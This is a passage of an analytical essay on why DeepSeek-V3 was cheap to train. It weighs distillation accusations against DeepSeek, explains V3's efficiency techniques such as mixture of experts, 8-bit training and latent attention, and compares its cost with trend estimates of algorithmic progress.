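Anthropic published its own findings eleven days after the memo, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its model Claude to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to reconstruct, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others asked it to grade answers against criteria, and those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had also apparently collected inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic said the accounts involved shared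 payment methods and timing, and that it had traced them to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

Anthropic's accusation is the most specific, but the company gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not name the model it was for. Anthropic attributed another 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax, so DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the three companies' total.

The 150,000 exchanges could still have been useful. If they averaged as many tokens as R1's fine-tuning samples, they totaled 0.8 billion tokens, or 0.005% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but it is nearly a fifth the size of R1's fine-tuning set. DeepSeek used only 66,000 pairs of responses to train the model that judged how helpful R1's answers were, so 150,000 gradings by a strong model would be plenty for a similar purpose.

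Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and uses its post to argue for export controls. It claims that Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". A count of exchanges doesn't establish that, because it doesn't measure how much training on them improved a model. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate when companies use it on their own models. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the dispute as being over where standard industry practice ends and fraud begins.

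Several people used the new disclosures to reinterpret DeepSeek's earlier success. An article in Just Security concluded from them that China's apparent efficiency gains had not come from engineering alone. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, said the committee found in 2025 that DeepSeek had probably made R1 from OpenAI's models. The committee's own summary mentions neither R1 nor OpenAI in that finding. In a White House memo that April, the presidential adviser Michael Kratsios warned that distillation could produce models that seem comparable "on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost", ASIS International reports.

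Kratsios' warning may be right about some models, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so nothing its employees did in 2025 or 2026 can have made V3 cheaper. Later activity makes it more believable that the company had done the same earlier, but it is direct evidence only about later models, such as V4.

### What copying could have saved

Even if the accusers are right and DeepSeek copied rivals' answers throughout 2024, the copying would barely have changed the reported cost. The accusations mainly describe copying that helps with post-training, which accounts for $10,000 of V3's $5.576 million. Copying could have reduced the rest only if rivals' outputs replaced or improved a large part of the pre-training data.

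The possible saving on R1 is also small. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 4.3 billion tokens of data. At o1's price of $60 per million output tokens, buying that many from OpenAI would have cost about $259,000, nearly as much as the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for all of R1's additional training. DeepSeek also couldn't have bought o1's full reasoning, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of it.

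Copying would have saved much more on work that the published figures exclude. A developer with access to a strong model can use it to write examples, grade experiments and check data, so it needs fewer people and fewer failed attempts. Anthropic makes this argument when it says distillation lets a company acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time. If DeepSeek did copy, its total research spending would have been lower than that of a company working alone, but the savings would barely have changed the $5.576 million figure.

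### Who should bear the teacher's cost?

Whether to include a teacher model's cost in the cost of its student depends on what one wants to know. For example, the final training of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model cost no more than about $4,000, but the model also needed Alibaba's base model and samples from the R1 project. R1 and its own base model cost $5.86 million.

The cost of reaching this capability from scratch includes all of these, because without the teacher there would have been no samples to learn from. But a company that only wants to catch up doesn't have to pay for developing the teacher, since R1 already exists and DeepSeek gives away the model's weights. The company pays only to run R1 and train on the results, so the few thousand dollars are its real cost.

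For V3 and its internal teacher, the two questions have nearly the same answer, because DeepSeek paid for both models and the teacher adds little to the total cost. The answers would differ if the teacher belonged to a rival, because the rival would already have paid to develop it and the student's developer would pay at most for access.

Even then, adding the whole cost of GPT-4o to V3's would be wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to serve its own customers, and any number of developers could have trained models on its outputs. Adding the full amount to each developer's costs would count the same training run many times. An estimate of the cost of starting from nothing should include each model that the student model needed, counted once no matter how many other models were trained on its outputs.

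Epoch AI notes that some studies of algorithmic progress try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, because a distilled model can reach a given score with much less computing than its teacher needed. It is reasonable to include such models when measuring how quickly followers can catch up. But a developer at the frontier has no stronger rival to copy, so a low training cost that depends on a rival's outputs is weak evidence of what the next advance will cost.

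## Which techniques made the training run cheap?

If copying explains so little of V3's low pre-training cost, DeepSeek's model design and the way it ran the training must explain most of it. The GPU-hours needed depend on the FLOP per token, the number of tokens and the useful FLOP each chip does per hour.

V3's mixture-of-experts design lowers the FLOP needed per token. DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers and carefully scheduled the traffic between chips, which raised the useful FLOP per hour. It trained the model to predict an extra token at each position, hoping it would learn more from the same text. Latent attention, which is often listed with these techniques, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run.

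### Using a small part of the model for each token

A conventional, or dense, language model runs every token through all its parameters. Most of these are in feed-forward blocks, one per layer, which process each token separately. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this block with 257 much smaller ones, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256, the routed experts, suits the token, and chooses 8. The layer weights the outputs of these 8 by their scores and adds them to the shared expert's output.

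If every token had passed through all the parameters, the six-FLOP rule would give:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Pre-training V3, with 37 billion active parameters, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times as much to train on the same data. At the speed V3's chips reached, that would have taken about 48 million GPU-hours, or $97 million at $2 an hour. But the factor of 18 overstates the saving, because such a model would probably also have been better than V3, and a fairer comparison is with a dense model of the same ability.

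DeepSeek's researchers had made that comparison on smaller models. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) trained a mixture of experts with 16 billion parameters on the same 2 trillion tokens as an earlier dense model with 7 billion. The two performed about equally well, but the mixture of experts used about 40% as much computation. In a preliminary test, a mixture of experts with 145 billion parameters matched a dense model with 67 billion using 28.5% of the computation, or perhaps as little as 18.2%.

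By those results, a dense model needs about 2.5 to 5.5 times as much computation as an equally good mixture of experts. A dense model as good as V3 would therefore have cost $13 million to $29 million to pre-train. The saving may have been larger, because V3 uses only 5.5% of its parameters for each token, while the 16-billion-parameter model uses about 17%.

Earlier mixtures of experts often had only 8 or 16 large experts per layer. Dai and colleagues split them into smaller ones and activated more of them, which leaves the amount of arithmetic unchanged but allows far more combinations. There are 120 ways to choose 2 experts out of 16. If each expert is split into four, there are about 4.4 billion ways to choose 8 out of 64. The shared expert is meant to learn what is useful for every token, so that the others don't each have to learn it. A 2-billion-parameter model built this way performed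 about as well as a model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation that used GShard, an older Google design.

### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn very little, and the chips that hold them sit idle until the busy chips finish. To correct this, developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the error that training reduces. But a penalty strong enough to even out the load makes the model worse at predicting text.

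Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed adding an adjustable number, the bias, to each expert's score:

chosen experts = those with the highest (score + bias)

After each batch, the algorithm lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer. In the main tests, each adjustment was 0.001. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. The layer still weights their outputs by the original scores, so the correction doesn't directly interfere with what the model is learning.

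In a test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the usual penalty left the busiest expert in a layer with an average of 52% more tokens than under a perfectly even split. With the bias, the busiest expert handled only 4% more. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 7.97 with the penalty and 7.92 with the bias. The method's main benefit was therefore a more even load, with a very small gain in quality. The comparison used only one strength of penalty, and a stronger one would have evened out the load more but reduced quality somewhat.

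Letting each expert choose its tokens also balances the load perfectly, but it lets later tokens in a passage affect which experts process earlier ones. Wang and colleagues calculated that in a nine-layer model this could leak 50 bits of information per token, enough to identify the next token the model is supposed to predict. Another approach solves a large assignment problem for every batch, whereas the bias needs just one small update. DeepSeek used the bias again in V4, according to the current version of *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025).

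### Calculating with 8-bit numbers

DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of V3's large multiplications. This halved the memory those numbers took up and roughly doubled the chips' peak speed, so the same number of operations took less time.

8-bit numbers are imprecise. One common format has only eight values from 1 up to 2, spaced 0.125 apart, so it stores 1.05 as 1. Its range is also narrow, with a largest value of 448, and it rounds anything below about 0.001 to zero. A few very large numbers in a table can therefore force the software to scale everything down so far that the small ones round to zero.

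DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, so that an unusually large number reduces the precision of only its own group. Zhao and colleagues describe groups of 128 numbers for the data flowing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for its parameters.

Rounding errors also build up when a chip adds thousands of products together. In 8-bit mode, the H800 keeps only 13 binary digits of the fraction in these running sums. DeepSeek's software moved partial results to other units on the chip that add more precisely, which took some extra time. The researchers tested the whole scheme on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. Accuracy was less than 0.25% worse than with 16-bit numbers.

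8-bit arithmetic can't have made the run twice as fast, because it speeds up only part of the work. The chips also spent time moving and rescaling data, and their average speed was well below even the 16-bit peak.

### Hiding the traffic between chips

A mixture of experts reduces arithmetic but requires a lot of communication. Epoch AI estimated that sending the data out during prediction could alone take about 11 days over the network between machines. Data must travel out and back for both predictions and corrections, and these four transfers would take about 45 days in total, nearly as long as the whole run.

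DeepSeek first reduced the amount of data on that network. Each of eight machines held 32 of a layer's 256 routed experts, and a routing rule restricted each token to experts on at most four machines. The token's data crossed the network once for each of those machines, and faster links inside the machine then passed it to the right chips. In practice, those links carried about 160 gigabytes per second, compared with about 40 for the network. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers, which halved its size.

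Sending each token to four machines instead of eight experts halves the 11 days, and using 8-bit numbers halves that again, to slightly under 3. The returning results stayed in 16 bits, so they would take nearly 6 days. If the corrections involve as much traffic as both of these steps combined, the total is about 17 days instead of Epoch AI's 45. This is a rough estimate because it ignores delays and the traffic inside each machine.

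DeepSeek kept its chips computing during much of the remaining data transfer. It used a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs the predictions for one small batch with the corrections for another, so that a chip can work on one batch while the other's data is travelling.

With DualPipe, the chips worked on predictions and corrections together for about 14 of the 19.9 seconds in each training step, according to Zhao and colleagues' timings. They were idle for about 2 seconds, or 10% of the step, because some had to wait for others at the beginning and end. The overlap also tied up the processing units that DeepSeek had set aside for communication.

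### Predicting two tokens at a time

DeepSeek added a small module to V3 that predicts one token further ahead, so the model learns from two predictions at each position in the text instead of one. The module has only one layer, so it adds a few percent to the computation in training. It can make training cheaper only if the model needs less text to reach the same ability.

In DeepSeek's trial with two 229-billion-parameter models, the module raised the programming score by about nine points, which is about 15 more correct answers on a test of only 164 problems. Mathematics scores rose much less, from 72.3% to 74.0% on school-level problems and from 38.6% to 39.8% on competition problems. The score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 67.5% to 66.6%. In a second experiment with a 16-billion-parameter model, the module raised both the programming and the MMLU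 scores.

The module seems to have helped overall, but these scores aren't enough to calculate how many GPU-hours it saved. To find that out, DeepSeek would have had to train the model without the module on more text until it scored as well.

The benefit is easier to measure when the model is generating text. The module predicts a second token, and the main model checks it while computing the next step. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions were right, and that V3 produced text 1.8 times as fast as without the module.

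### Latent attention saves money later

When a model processes a token, it uses a step called attention to compare that token with every earlier one in the text. Each earlier token has two lists of numbers, a key for judging how relevant the token is and a value that carries its content. While the model writes an answer, it keeps these lists in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In a long conversation, the cache takes up a lot of memory.

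Multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version instead. If h is the list of 7,168 numbers that represents a token in one layer, then:

c = D × h

key = Uₖ × c, value = Uᵥ × c

D, Uₖ and Uᵥ are tables of parameters that the model learns during training. D compresses h into c, a list of just 512 numbers, and the other two expand c into the keys and values, which have 32,768 numbers altogether. The model stores c and 64 further numbers that record the token's position. At two bytes per number, over 61 layers, the cache needs:

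(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

This matches the 70 kilobytes per token that Zhao and colleagues report. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, although it already shares keys and values between parts of its attention mechanism. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, the cache takes about 9 gigabytes in V3 and 66 gigabytes in Llama. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one chip can hold the caches of far more conversations with V3 than with Llama.

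Pre-training gains almost nothing from this. The model processes all the tokens in a passage together, so it doesn't need to keep a cache from one generated token to the next. It still has to compare the tokens with each other, and those comparisons made up only about 11% of V3's arithmetic per token anyway.

Latent attention can increase the arithmetic needed to run the model. Epoch AI estimated that attention takes as much arithmetic as the rest of V3 once the text reaches about 5,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, this happens at about 50,000 tokens. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because generating text one token at a time tends to be limited by memory, not arithmetic.

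Latent attention might have reduced training costs in two indirect ways. R1's reinforcement learning required the model to write millions of long answers, and a smaller cache makes those cheaper to generate. Latent attention may also make the model better for the same amount of training. In DeepSeek's tests for V2, it outperformed the common alternatives, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those tests.

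Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) names latent attention, the mixture-of-experts improvements and multi-token prediction as the techniques that let V3 use about a tenth of Llama 3's compute. Of the three, only the mixture of experts directly reduces the arithmetic in pre-training, so the list overstates the contribution of latent attention, unless latent attention considerably improved the model's quality.

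### Which ideas were new?

DeepSeek had published much of V3's design before it announced the model. Mohanty traces latent attention and DeepSeek's version of the mixture of experts to V2, which DeepSeek released seven months earlier. Latent attention is the memory-saving component that Patel and colleagues said took a long time to develop. DeepSeek based multi-token prediction on work by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta.

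| Technique | Where it came from | What it mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Many small experts plus a shared one | DeepSeek, January 2024 | arithmetic in training and running |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | memory while running |
| Balancing by bias | DeepSeek, August 2024 | waiting time in training |
| Multi-token prediction | Gloeckle and colleagues, adapted for V3 | time while running, possibly training data |
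| 8-bit training | Nvidia's software, with new scaling methods for V3 | time and memory in training |
| Four-machine routing limit | V3, based on a similar rule in V2 | network traffic |
| DualPipe | V3 | waiting time in training |

The newest techniques in V3 were mostly engineering that kept the chips busy. Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but Zhao and colleagues knew of no earlier large open model that used it. Companies with closed models may have used it earlier.

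The general idea of a mixture of experts dates from 1991, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini reportedly used it before V3 (TechTalks, *Under the hood*, 2025). Llama 3.1 405B has a standard dense design instead, and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta attributes its improvements mainly to better data and larger scale. Comparing V3 with Llama can therefore make DeepSeek's methods look newer than they were, because some of the gap between the two models comes from an approach that other American companies apparently already used.

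It is harder to tell whether American companies also had DeepSeek's other techniques. Amodei praised DeepSeek's work on the key-value cache and said it had pushed the mixture of experts further than anyone before, but he left open whether American companies had already found some of the same improvements. Epoch AI compared V3 with the leading American companies' models, and its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind in software efficiency. Those companies publish so little about their methods that outsiders can't check this directly.

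### Did export controls force DeepSeek to innovate?

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the American rules might be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there were finding ways to do more with limited computing power. Amodei disagreed, writing that the controls "were not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations and that the company's resources were not much smaller than those of its American rivals. He attributed its success to talented engineers.

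DeepSeek's engineers give Brookings's view some support. Under the export rules, the H800's links inside each machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Zhao and colleagues say this is why they avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training, which requires constant communication, and transferred data while the chips were computing. They also say that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that DeepSeek was hardly short of resources, even if the company had other chips elsewhere.

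But slow links can't explain why DeepSeek chose a mixture of experts, which probably saved more than any other technique. That design sends much more data between chips than a dense one, so a developer worried mainly about slow links would have avoided it. Google had developed it for language models without facing any export controls. Latent attention wasn't a response to the H800's particular weakness either, since it reduces memory use and the H800 has as much memory as an H100.

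A shortage of chips is a more plausible motive, because a company short of chips benefits from any method that needs less arithmetic, but companies with plenty of chips have the same incentive. Amodei says every leading developer regularly finds ways to get more from its computing and uses the savings to train better models. The controls clearly influenced how DeepSeek ran V3 on its chips, but there is much less evidence that they led to the model's design. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to a combination of chip purchases, in-house expertise and incremental improvements, rather than to a single breakthrough.

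Chip export controls could also hold back the research that makes training cheaper. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most valuable methods tend to show their benefits only at large scale, so researchers with few chips have trouble finding and testing them. Josephson puts V3's main techniques in this group, but the paper's experiments can't confirm this because they used a model with only 165 million parameters and no mixture of experts.

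DeepSeek's tests suggest that some of its techniques could be developed without many chips. Its small experts did well in a 2-billion-parameter model, and its balancing method worked in a model half that size. But DeepSeek also tested 8-bit training on a 230-billion-parameter model before committing to the final run, and a company with very few chips could not have run that test.

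## Was DeepSeek-V3 cheaper than the trend predicted?

DeepSeek's techniques saved computation, but its rivals were also learning to train models with less. V3's low cost is surprising only if it was lower than the ordinary pace of progress would predict. V3 cost about a sixth of what the trend predicted when starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but roughly the predicted amount when starting from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

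### The test

The comparison needs an older reference model, a rate of progress and an allowance for any difference in ability:

excess efficiency = (reference model's cost ÷ V3's cost) ÷ (capability gap × yearly rate ^ years elapsed)

The first bracket is how many times cheaper V3 was than the reference model, and the second is how many times cheaper the trend predicted it would be. If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold each year, a developer who matches a one-year-old model should pay a quarter of what that model cost.

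A developer whose model is worse than the older reference model should pay even less, so the formula includes a capability gap. The gap is the factor by which DeepSeek would have had to increase V3's training compute to match the reference model. It is 1 if the models are equally good, more than 1 if V3 is worse, and less than 1 if V3 is better.

A result near 1 means V3 was on trend. A result of 3 means it cost a third of what the trend predicted, and 0.5 means it cost twice what the trend predicted.

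### Compared with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, five months before V3. Training it took 30.84 million GPU-hours, against 2.788 million for V3. The hours are comparable because Meta's H100s and DeepSeek's H800s do arithmetic at the same speed. At a rate of 4× a year, the expected saving over five months is 4^(5/12), or about 1.8:

(30.84 ÷ 2.788) ÷ (1 × 1.8) ≈ 11.1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 6

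This assumes the models were equally capable, which may be unfair to V3. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) judged Llama's performance "comparable or worse". If V3's lead was equal to the gain from doubling compute, the gap is 0.5 and the result is 12.

Comparisons like this one made V3 look like a breakthrough. In the post that Willison quoted, Andrej Karpathy wrote that this level of ability was "supposed to require clusters of closer to 16K GPUs", about eight times as many as DeepSeek used. He said V3 would be a highly impressive piece of research and engineering if it also did well in tests that were still under way.

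### Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Amodei compared V3 with his own company's model, Sonnet, and concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He guessed that costs were falling about 4× a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected a model of the same quality to be 3 to 4 times cheaper by then. He thought V3 was worse than Sonnet by about 2× on the scaling curve, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek. He multiplied 4 by 2 and concluded that it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost an eighth as much as the American models.

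Amodei would not give Sonnet's exact cost, saying only that it was "a few $10M's". If it was $30 million, for example, Sonnet cost 5.4 times as much as V3. That is about 0.7 of the 8-fold difference Amodei expected from the trend, so V3 would have been somewhat more expensive than the trend predicted.

But Amodei's 8 is a little too high on his own dates. He counted the months up to his essay in late January 2025, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December. Elsewhere in the essay he describes the American models as 7 to 10 months older. Using the midpoint, 8.5 months:

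5.4 ÷ (2 × 4^(8.5/12)) ≈ 5.4 ÷ 5.3 ≈ 1.0

This result is much less certain than it looks. It falls to 0.7 if Sonnet cost $20 million and rises to 1.7 if Sonnet cost $50 million. Amodei also did not say how Anthropic calculates training costs. If his figure counts the chips' depreciation during training, Sonnet's cost at rental prices, the basis DeepSeek used, might be about twice as high, which would double the result.

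The capability gap is just as uncertain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes V3 as comparable to Sonnet overall but slightly worse at software engineering. With no gap, the result is 2. Amodei found Sonnet much better at real-world programming, and a gap of 4 would lower the result to 0.5.

Anthropic also released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which the June version scores 1.81 and the October version 1.97. They also estimated how far extra training compute moves a model up the scale:

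equivalent increase in compute = e^(difference in score ÷ 0.168)

The difference of 0.16 between the two versions of Sonnet is equivalent to about 2.6 times as much compute, which is more than Amodei allowed for the entire gap between V3 and Sonnet. His training dates fit the June version, but he may have been comparing V3's abilities with those of the newer one.

### Why the two results differ

Meta and DeepSeek trained on nearly the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens each. By the six-FLOP rule, the difference in computation then depends only on the active parameters:

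405 billion ÷ 37 billion ≈ 10.9

This accounts for almost all of the elevenfold difference in GPU-hours. The comparison therefore partly reflects Meta's choice of a dense model at a time when OpenAI and Google were reportedly already using mixtures of experts.

One way to estimate that part is to ask what would remain if Meta had built an equally good mixture-of-experts model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate from earlier research that the design reduces computation by a factor of about 2. DeepSeek's tests on smaller models suggested a factor of 2.5 to 5.5. Sanderson and colleagues settled on 7, based on the Switch Transformer, an earlier Google model.

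| Estimate | Saving from a mixture of experts | V3's remaining excess efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2× | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek's tests | 2.5× to 5.5× | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 7× | 0.9 |

Most of V3's advantage over Llama could thus come from a design that other leading developers already had. The remaining advantage is between nothing and a factor of about 3, which overlaps with the plausible results for Sonnet.

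*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), a statistical comparison of 809 models, supports the same conclusion. It uses each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates each score into four parts: the effect of training compute, the progress shared by all developers, the developer's own lasting advantage, and effects specific to that model.

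They ran one version of this analysis on 61 larger models from well-known developers. Its coefficients can be converted into differences in efficiency:

ratio of efficiency = 10^(difference between developer effects ÷ 0.467)

DeepSeek's effect is 2.434 and Meta's is 2.028, so DeepSeek needed about one-seventh as much compute as Meta to get the same score. But the two leading closed developers, Anthropic at 2.612 and OpenAI at 2.726, were about 2.4 and 4.2 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

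The numbers are too rough to settle the question. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their models' size or training data, so Mertens and colleagues had to use one website's estimates. The differences between DeepSeek and the two American companies are also smaller than the margins of error. In the full sample, which is mostly small models, Meta is estimated to be about twice as efficient as DeepSeek. An average over all of DeepSeek's models in the sample also may not reflect V3's efficiency.

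Their results do show how much models vary in efficiency. Even after they allowed for the developer and the date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. If that variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, two models picked at random would differ by a factor of 6 or more over a third of the time. Large models probably vary less, since developers take more care over an expensive run. Still, a sixfold difference between two models is weak evidence that the trend has changed.

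### How fast is the trend?

Both calculations used Amodei's guess of 4× a year. Researchers have published estimates from less than 2× to 20×, with ranges that extend much further.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence on how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. Ho's best guess was 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×, though Ho said the guess might change from day to day. Some researchers estimate this rate by picking a level of capability, finding the model that reaches it with the least compute at each date, and measuring how fast that minimum falls. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time.

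Ho and colleagues used a statistical model and estimated 6× a year, but the answer depended heavily on which models they used to work out how much extra compute helps. The first two generations of Meta's Llama gave 5× and 4×, while Llama 3.1 gave 20×. They found no clear reason for the difference. When they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9×.

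An analysis on the forum LessWrong, included in Epoch AI's review, found a median of 16×, and its final estimate was 20×. It measures catch-up progress, so it counts the savings from training on the outputs of existing models. Other companies had already matched V3's ability by December 2024, so a catch-up rate is arguably the right rate for this test.

| Source | What it measures | Compute saved per year |
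|---|---|---|
| LessWrong analysis | catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 20× (range 2× to 200×) |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (range 2× to 50×) |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models, without distillation | 6× (range 1× to 50×) |
| Amodei | cost at leading companies, including better chips | 4× |
| Mertens and colleagues | progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.4× |
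| Gundlach and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |

The 3.4× figure is an annual rate converted from Mertens and colleagues' result, a 7.5-fold gain between two periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. The 2.1× figure comes from the current version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, and Ho quotes 2.23× from an earlier version.

Estimates that follow the most compute-efficient model at each date are very sensitive to individual models. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would be a gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. By the same arithmetic, V3's elevenfold saving over Llama in five months would be 320× a year. It is much more likely that Grok 4 and Llama were inefficient for their time.

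The statistical models have a different weakness. An earlier paper that Ho co-wrote, which found a rate of 3× a year, assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this clearly false, and cites a critic who calculated that correcting it could make the rate up to 9 times slower. The assumption is a particular problem here because the test is meant to show whether one developer had better methods than the others.

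Amodei's figure may also be too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by a writer who admits to having no experience of training language models, points out that 4× a year for seven years is a gain of about 16,000 times, which it calls implausible for algorithms alone. It suggests that some gains are being counted twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, utilisation may fall from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for data. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain, but an outside observer would see only that the company had bought more computing.

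Amodei said that better chips contribute to the falling cost, but they should not count in the comparison with Llama, because the H100 and H800 belong to the same generation. The essay cites an estimate that chips deliver about 30% more computation per dollar each year. Removing that gain from Amodei's 4× leaves about 3.1×, which raises the Llama result slightly, from 6.2 to 6.9.

He also pointed to prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, did better on almost all tests and cost customers about a tenth as much, a price drop of about 6× a year. But prices include profit margins, so they reflect training costs only indirectly.

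### How much comes from better data

A rate of 10× a year is hard to explain with new algorithms. Ho compares V3 with GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. At that rate, V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are not very different.

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading because researchers apply it to every improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Early developers trained on lightly filtered web pages. Later developers selected their text carefully, generated more with other models, and paid specialists to write examples for the tasks they cared about.

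*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested this directly by training small models with different combinations of model recipes and data sets, using one published recipe and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest data set was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Researchers made the newest by collecting pages from across the web and training a program to select the pages most useful for training models.

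The newest data reduced the compute a model needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, equivalent to 1.57× a year, which is much less than the factor of 44 that multiplying the two would give.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains overlap. The improvements they tested would have given a 21.7-fold saving if their effects had multiplied, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Estimating V3's efficiency by multiplying the savings from each of its techniques would therefore be a mistake.

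Data may matter less for a model like V3 than it did in these experiments. V3's pre-training used about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest run in Patel and Han's study. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on poor text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would leave too little.

Better data could still explain part of V3's advantage over Llama. Epoch AI attributed the advantage mainly to design, but would not have been surprised if DeepSeek's data was better too. DeepSeek called its text high-quality and diverse but documented little else about it, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. The result of the test doesn't change either way, because algorithmic progress includes better data.

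### Methods that pay off at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues have a different explanation for the high rates. Nearly all current language models, including V3 and Llama, use a design called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with an older design, the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a stricter one.

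Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this growing advantage to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a 352-fold saving in compute. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, published in 2022, multiplied that saving by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023.

If this is right, the measured rate of progress partly reflects growing budgets. A larger Transformer saves more compute relative to an LSTM, even if nobody has had a new idea since the Transformer was invented. Comparing large new models with small old ones makes these larger savings look like continuing progress.

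The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, far fewer than V3, so the figure of 352 depends on extending a line far beyond the data. They also say that other researchers might get better results from LSTMs with more careful tuning.

DeepSeek and Meta both trained Transformers after 2022, and Anthropic almost certainly did too, so the switch to Transformers can't explain any of the difference between their costs. A trend rate that includes gains from that switch predicts too large a saving over a few months in 2024, which makes V3 look less impressive than it was.

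*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all other improvements to the core design since 2018 have together raised efficiency by a factor of less than 10, or about 30% a year. At that rate, V3's excess efficiency would be 9.9 compared with Llama and 2.2 compared with Sonnet. But 30% a year is too low for the whole trend because it leaves out gains from better data.

The benefit of a mixture of experts may itself grow with scale. Sanderson and colleagues think it is greatest in runs above 10²³ FLOP, and V3's pre-training used more than 30 times that. Gundlach and colleagues treat the saving as the same at every size. They use this to show how much a rate of improvement depends on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever-larger mixtures of experts improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs but not at all compared with dense Transformers, because its advantage over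 dense Transformers stays at 2×.

### The results at other rates

This table repeats both calculations with the same costs, dates and capability gaps as before, changing only the rate:

| Rate of progress per year | Compared with Llama 3.1 405B | Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 4× | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| 10× | 4.2 | 0.5 |
| 20× | 3.2 | 0.3 |

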